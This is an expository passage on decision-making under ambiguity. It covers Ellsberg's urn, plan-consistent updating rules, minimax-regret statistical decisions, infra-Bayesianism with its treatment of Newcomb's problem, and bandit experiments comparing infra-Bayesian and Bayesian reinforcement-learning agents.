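If the agent considers every y from 0 to 2/3 and every r from 1/3 to 1 possible, it must also consider every combination possible. P(red) could then be anything from 1/9 to 1, even though the agent knows it is 1/3. "Black or yellow" now scores 0, because y could be 0 and r could be 1. "Red or yellow" still scores 1/3, so the agent no longer makes Ellsberg's choices. The only rectangular sets that keep P(red) at 1/3 contain a single distribution, because changing y or r alone would change P(red). The agent can therefore be ambiguity averse about the urn only if it considers probabilities it knows to be false.

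Eran Hanany and Peter Klibanoff instead let updating depend on the choice the agent faces. In papers from 2007 and 2009, they studied rules that keep the planned act optimal after the agent learns something. On learning that the ball isn't yellow, for example, the agent could update only the distributions in which b is at least 1/3. Black would then score 1/2 and red 1/3, so the agent would keep to its plan.

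If yellow had paid nothing, the agent would have planned to bet on red, and could still do so after updating the whole set. The same evidence leads it to bet on black in one problem and on red in the other, depending on what a yellow ball would have paid. Machina's agent treats the risks it has already borne in the same way. This is a reasonable way to carry out a plan, but the updated probabilities no longer represent only what the agent believes about the urn.

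### Rules chosen before seeing the data

The same conflict arises in statistics when researchers choose a decision rule before they see their data. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (Lim and Park, 2026) examines how to tell whether they would still want to follow the rule afterwards. It concentrates on minimax regret, which differs from maxmin expected utility. Regret is the shortfall from the best result available in the true state of the world, and the minimax-regret rule has the smallest worst-case regret.

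In one example, the rule for choosing between a new treatment and no treatment is to add the successes among treated patients to the failures among untreated ones, and to treat if the total is more than half of all patients. Suppose 99 of 100 treated patients and 550 of 1,000 untreated patients do well. The total is 99 successes plus 450 failures, or 549, which is less than half of 1,100, so under this rule the treatment is not given.

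Lim and Park ask whether anyone could defend this rule after seeing the data. They look at the "least favourable" priors, the pessimistic beliefs under which the rule is the best choice. They prove that every such prior assigns probability 1 to the two success rates differing by one particular amount, here about 2.3 percentage points. The estimated difference in the data is 44 points, with a standard error of less than 2.

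The example is extreme, because the rule assumes that a fair coin assigns patients to the two groups, and a coin would almost never produce groups this unequal. Lim and Park found milder conflicts in data from an experiment in Saudi Arabia. The experiment tested whether men were more likely to sign their wives up for a job-matching service after their beliefs about other men's support for working women were corrected. In 18 subgroups, the rule led to withholding this information although a standard test at the 10% level supported providing it. The test supported providing it at the 5% level in only two of these subgroups, and the subgroups overlap and come from a search through many combinations of characteristics. These results show that the conflict can occur in practice, but not how often it matters.

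Lim and Park's remedy is to give each possible observation z a single probability μ(z) and allow ambiguity only about what remains unknown after it. Under the maxmin version, the agent chooses the rule that maximizes

Σ μ(z)·(min over P in Q(z) of E_P[u])

where Q(z) is the set of probabilities the agent will use after seeing z. Each term depends only on what the rule recommends after one observation, so the best rule remains best after every observation that the agent considers possible. The axioms behind the formula include the sure-thing principle for observations.

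This again rules out Ellsberg's choices for an agent that will learn whether the ball is yellow. If μ(yellow) is 1/3 and the agent then updates as before, "red or yellow" scores 1/3 + (2/3)·(1/3) = 5/9, and "black or yellow" scores 1/3 + (2/3)·0 = 1/3. The agent therefore plans to choose "red or yellow" from the start, and it sticks to that plan. To make Ellsberg's choices and still stick to its plans, an agent has to consider what would have happened if the ball had been yellow.

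### Infra-Bayesianism

Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of learning and decision for agents that cannot assign probabilities. Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel, posting as Vanessa and Diffractor, introduced it in 2020 in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*. They were interested in reinforcement learning, in which an artificial agent learns from rewards. Such an agent usually starts with a list of hypotheses and assumes that one of them describes its environment exactly. But an agent that is part of the world is too small to contain a full description of it.

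Kosoy explained the alternative in an interview with Filan (2021). Suppose the agent sees an endless string of zeros and ones in which every second digit is 0. It can learn this pattern without any theory of the other digits. Its hypothesis is the set of all probability distributions that fit the pattern. An average of those distributions would make definite predictions about the other digits, which the agent has no reason to believe. The agent can give ordinary probabilities to several such hypotheses, but within each one it judges a plan by its lowest expected utility under any distribution in the set.

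The agent chooses the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward. Diffractor and Vanessa call whatever picks the worst environment "Murphy". In their example, the agent sees the result of a fair coin toss and then says "heads" or "tails", without knowing which of two environments it is in. In Copy, it gets a reward of 1 for naming the side that came up and 0 otherwise. In Reverse Heads, it gets 0.5 if the coin lands tails, whatever it says. If the coin lands heads, it gets 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads".

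| Policy | Copy | Reverse Heads | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always say "tails" | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Name the side that came up | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The agent plans to always say "tails". Suppose the coin then lands heads. Heads was equally likely in both environments, and each answer is worth 1 in one environment and 0 in the other. An agent that just updated both environments would be indifferent between the answers and might abandon its plan.

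The infra-Bayesian agent also keeps the expected reward from the branch that did not happen. Its plan to say "tails" on tails contributed 0.5 in Copy and 0.25 in Reverse Heads. Saying "tails" on heads adds 0 or 0.5 to these, and saying "heads" adds 0.5 or 0, so the worst cases are again 0.5 and 0.25. The agent therefore needs more than a set of probability distributions. To each it attaches a scale λ and an offset b, and it values a reward function f at

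λ·E[f] + b

When the agent makes an observation, it removes the branches the observation rules out and adds their expected reward to b. It then scores each option by its lowest value across the set of probabilities. In the urn example, it would remember what yellow would have paid and stick with "black or yellow". This is Machina's method applied to sets of probabilities, so it raises the same question of why a reward the agent can no longer get should affect its choice.

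### Newcomb's problem and Nirvana

Kosoy regards predictors as a special case of an environment too complex to describe, because an agent can't completely model something that predicts the agent. In Newcomb's problem, the agent considers one environment in which the predictor expected one-boxing and filled the opaque box, and another in which it expected two-boxing and left the box empty. Diffractor and Vanessa add a rule that the agent goes to "Nirvana" and receives infinite reward if its choice contradicts the prediction.

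| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-box | $1,000,000 | Nirvana | $1,000,000 |
| Two-box | Nirvana | $1,000 | $1,000 |

Murphy never picks an environment that leads to Nirvana, so only correct predictions count, and the agent takes one box. Without Nirvana, the agent would take both boxes, as a maximin agent does, so worst-case scoring alone doesn't favour one-boxing. The Nirvana rule determines which prediction goes with each policy, so it works as a supposition rule. Each policy then has only one finite payoff, and an expected-utility maximizer that made the same supposition would also take one box.

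With infinite rewards, the method works only for policies that don't randomize, so the agent has to treat any coin it uses as part of the environment, where a predictor might be able to read it. Diffractor and Vanessa Kosoy suggest a version with finite rewards, but it covers fewer problems. Kosoy told Filan that infra-Bayesianism makes updateless choice mathematically precise and solves a very large class of the problems that motivated it, including counterfactual mugging. Unlike the usual form of updateless decision theory, infra-Bayesianism changes the evaluation rule as well as the supposition, and its worst-case scoring violates the sure-thing principle.

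### Tests with learning agents

In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built the first working infra-Bayesian agent for simple repeated choices. Most of their tests use a "bandit", in which the agent repeatedly picks one of two options, called arms, and may get a reward of 1. When the agent had no ambiguity, it behaved exactly like an ordinary Bayesian agent, as the theory predicts.

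In one test under ambiguity, an unknown mechanism could set the first arm's probability of reward anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7 and the second arm's anywhere from 0.4 to 0.8, and could change both every round. The infra-Bayesian agent always chose the second arm, which guarantees an average reward of at least 0.4 a round. In the worst case, this earns 0.3 less a round than the better arm would, while always choosing the first arm can earn 0.5 less. But the Bayesian agents it was compared with started out certain of one extreme pair of probabilities. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior would also choose the second arm.

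They also tested a version of Newcomb's problem with $1 in the transparent box and up to $10 in the opaque one. The agent took one box when the predictor was more than 55% accurate and both boxes when it was less accurate, which is the best policy in each case. But the agent already knew the payoffs, the predictor's accuracy and how the prediction depended on its policy, so it had nothing to learn. Evidential decision theory also recommends one-boxing here, so this test can't distinguish between the two theories.

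In the most informative test, one arm gave a reward 70% of the time and the other 30%, and the agent had to learn which was which. In a risky world, the 70% arm was also a trap, with a small chance of a loss of 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent treated it as ambiguous whether its world was safe or risky. Aryal and colleagues compared it with two Bayesian agents. A "greedy" agent always picked the arm with the higher expected reward, while an agent using Thompson sampling drew a hypothesis at random according to its probability and acted as if it were true.

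| Risky worlds | Agent | Initial probability of risky | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret | 95th-percentile regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | None | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 99% | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 99% | 7.5% | 28.8 | 124.8 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 65% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 1% | 64.5% | 595.2 | 950.4 |
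| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | None | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |
| 1% | Thompson sampling | 1% | 1.5% | 1.6 | 6.8 |

The infra-Bayesian agent did much better than Bayesian agents that wrongly thought the world was almost certainly safe, but no better than a greedy agent with accurate beliefs. When nearly all worlds were safe, the infra-Bayesian agent's median regret was about 100 times the greedy agent's. Each choice of the worse arm in a safe world adds 0.4 to regret, so a regret of 40 means the agent chose that arm about 100 times.

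The Bayesian agents failed because they were overconfident. In a safe world, an agent that knows which arm gives a reward more often gains 0.4 a round by choosing it. In a risky world, where that arm is trapped, the regret figures imply that choosing it loses 9.6 a round on average. An expected-reward maximizer will therefore avoid the arm if the chance of a risky world is above 4%. A Bayesian agent that began with even odds of a risky world would have had good reason to be cautious too, but the comparison didn't include one.

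The implementation handles only small sets of hypotheses, and only choices that don't affect later situations. The agent's regret still grows in proportion to the number of rounds.
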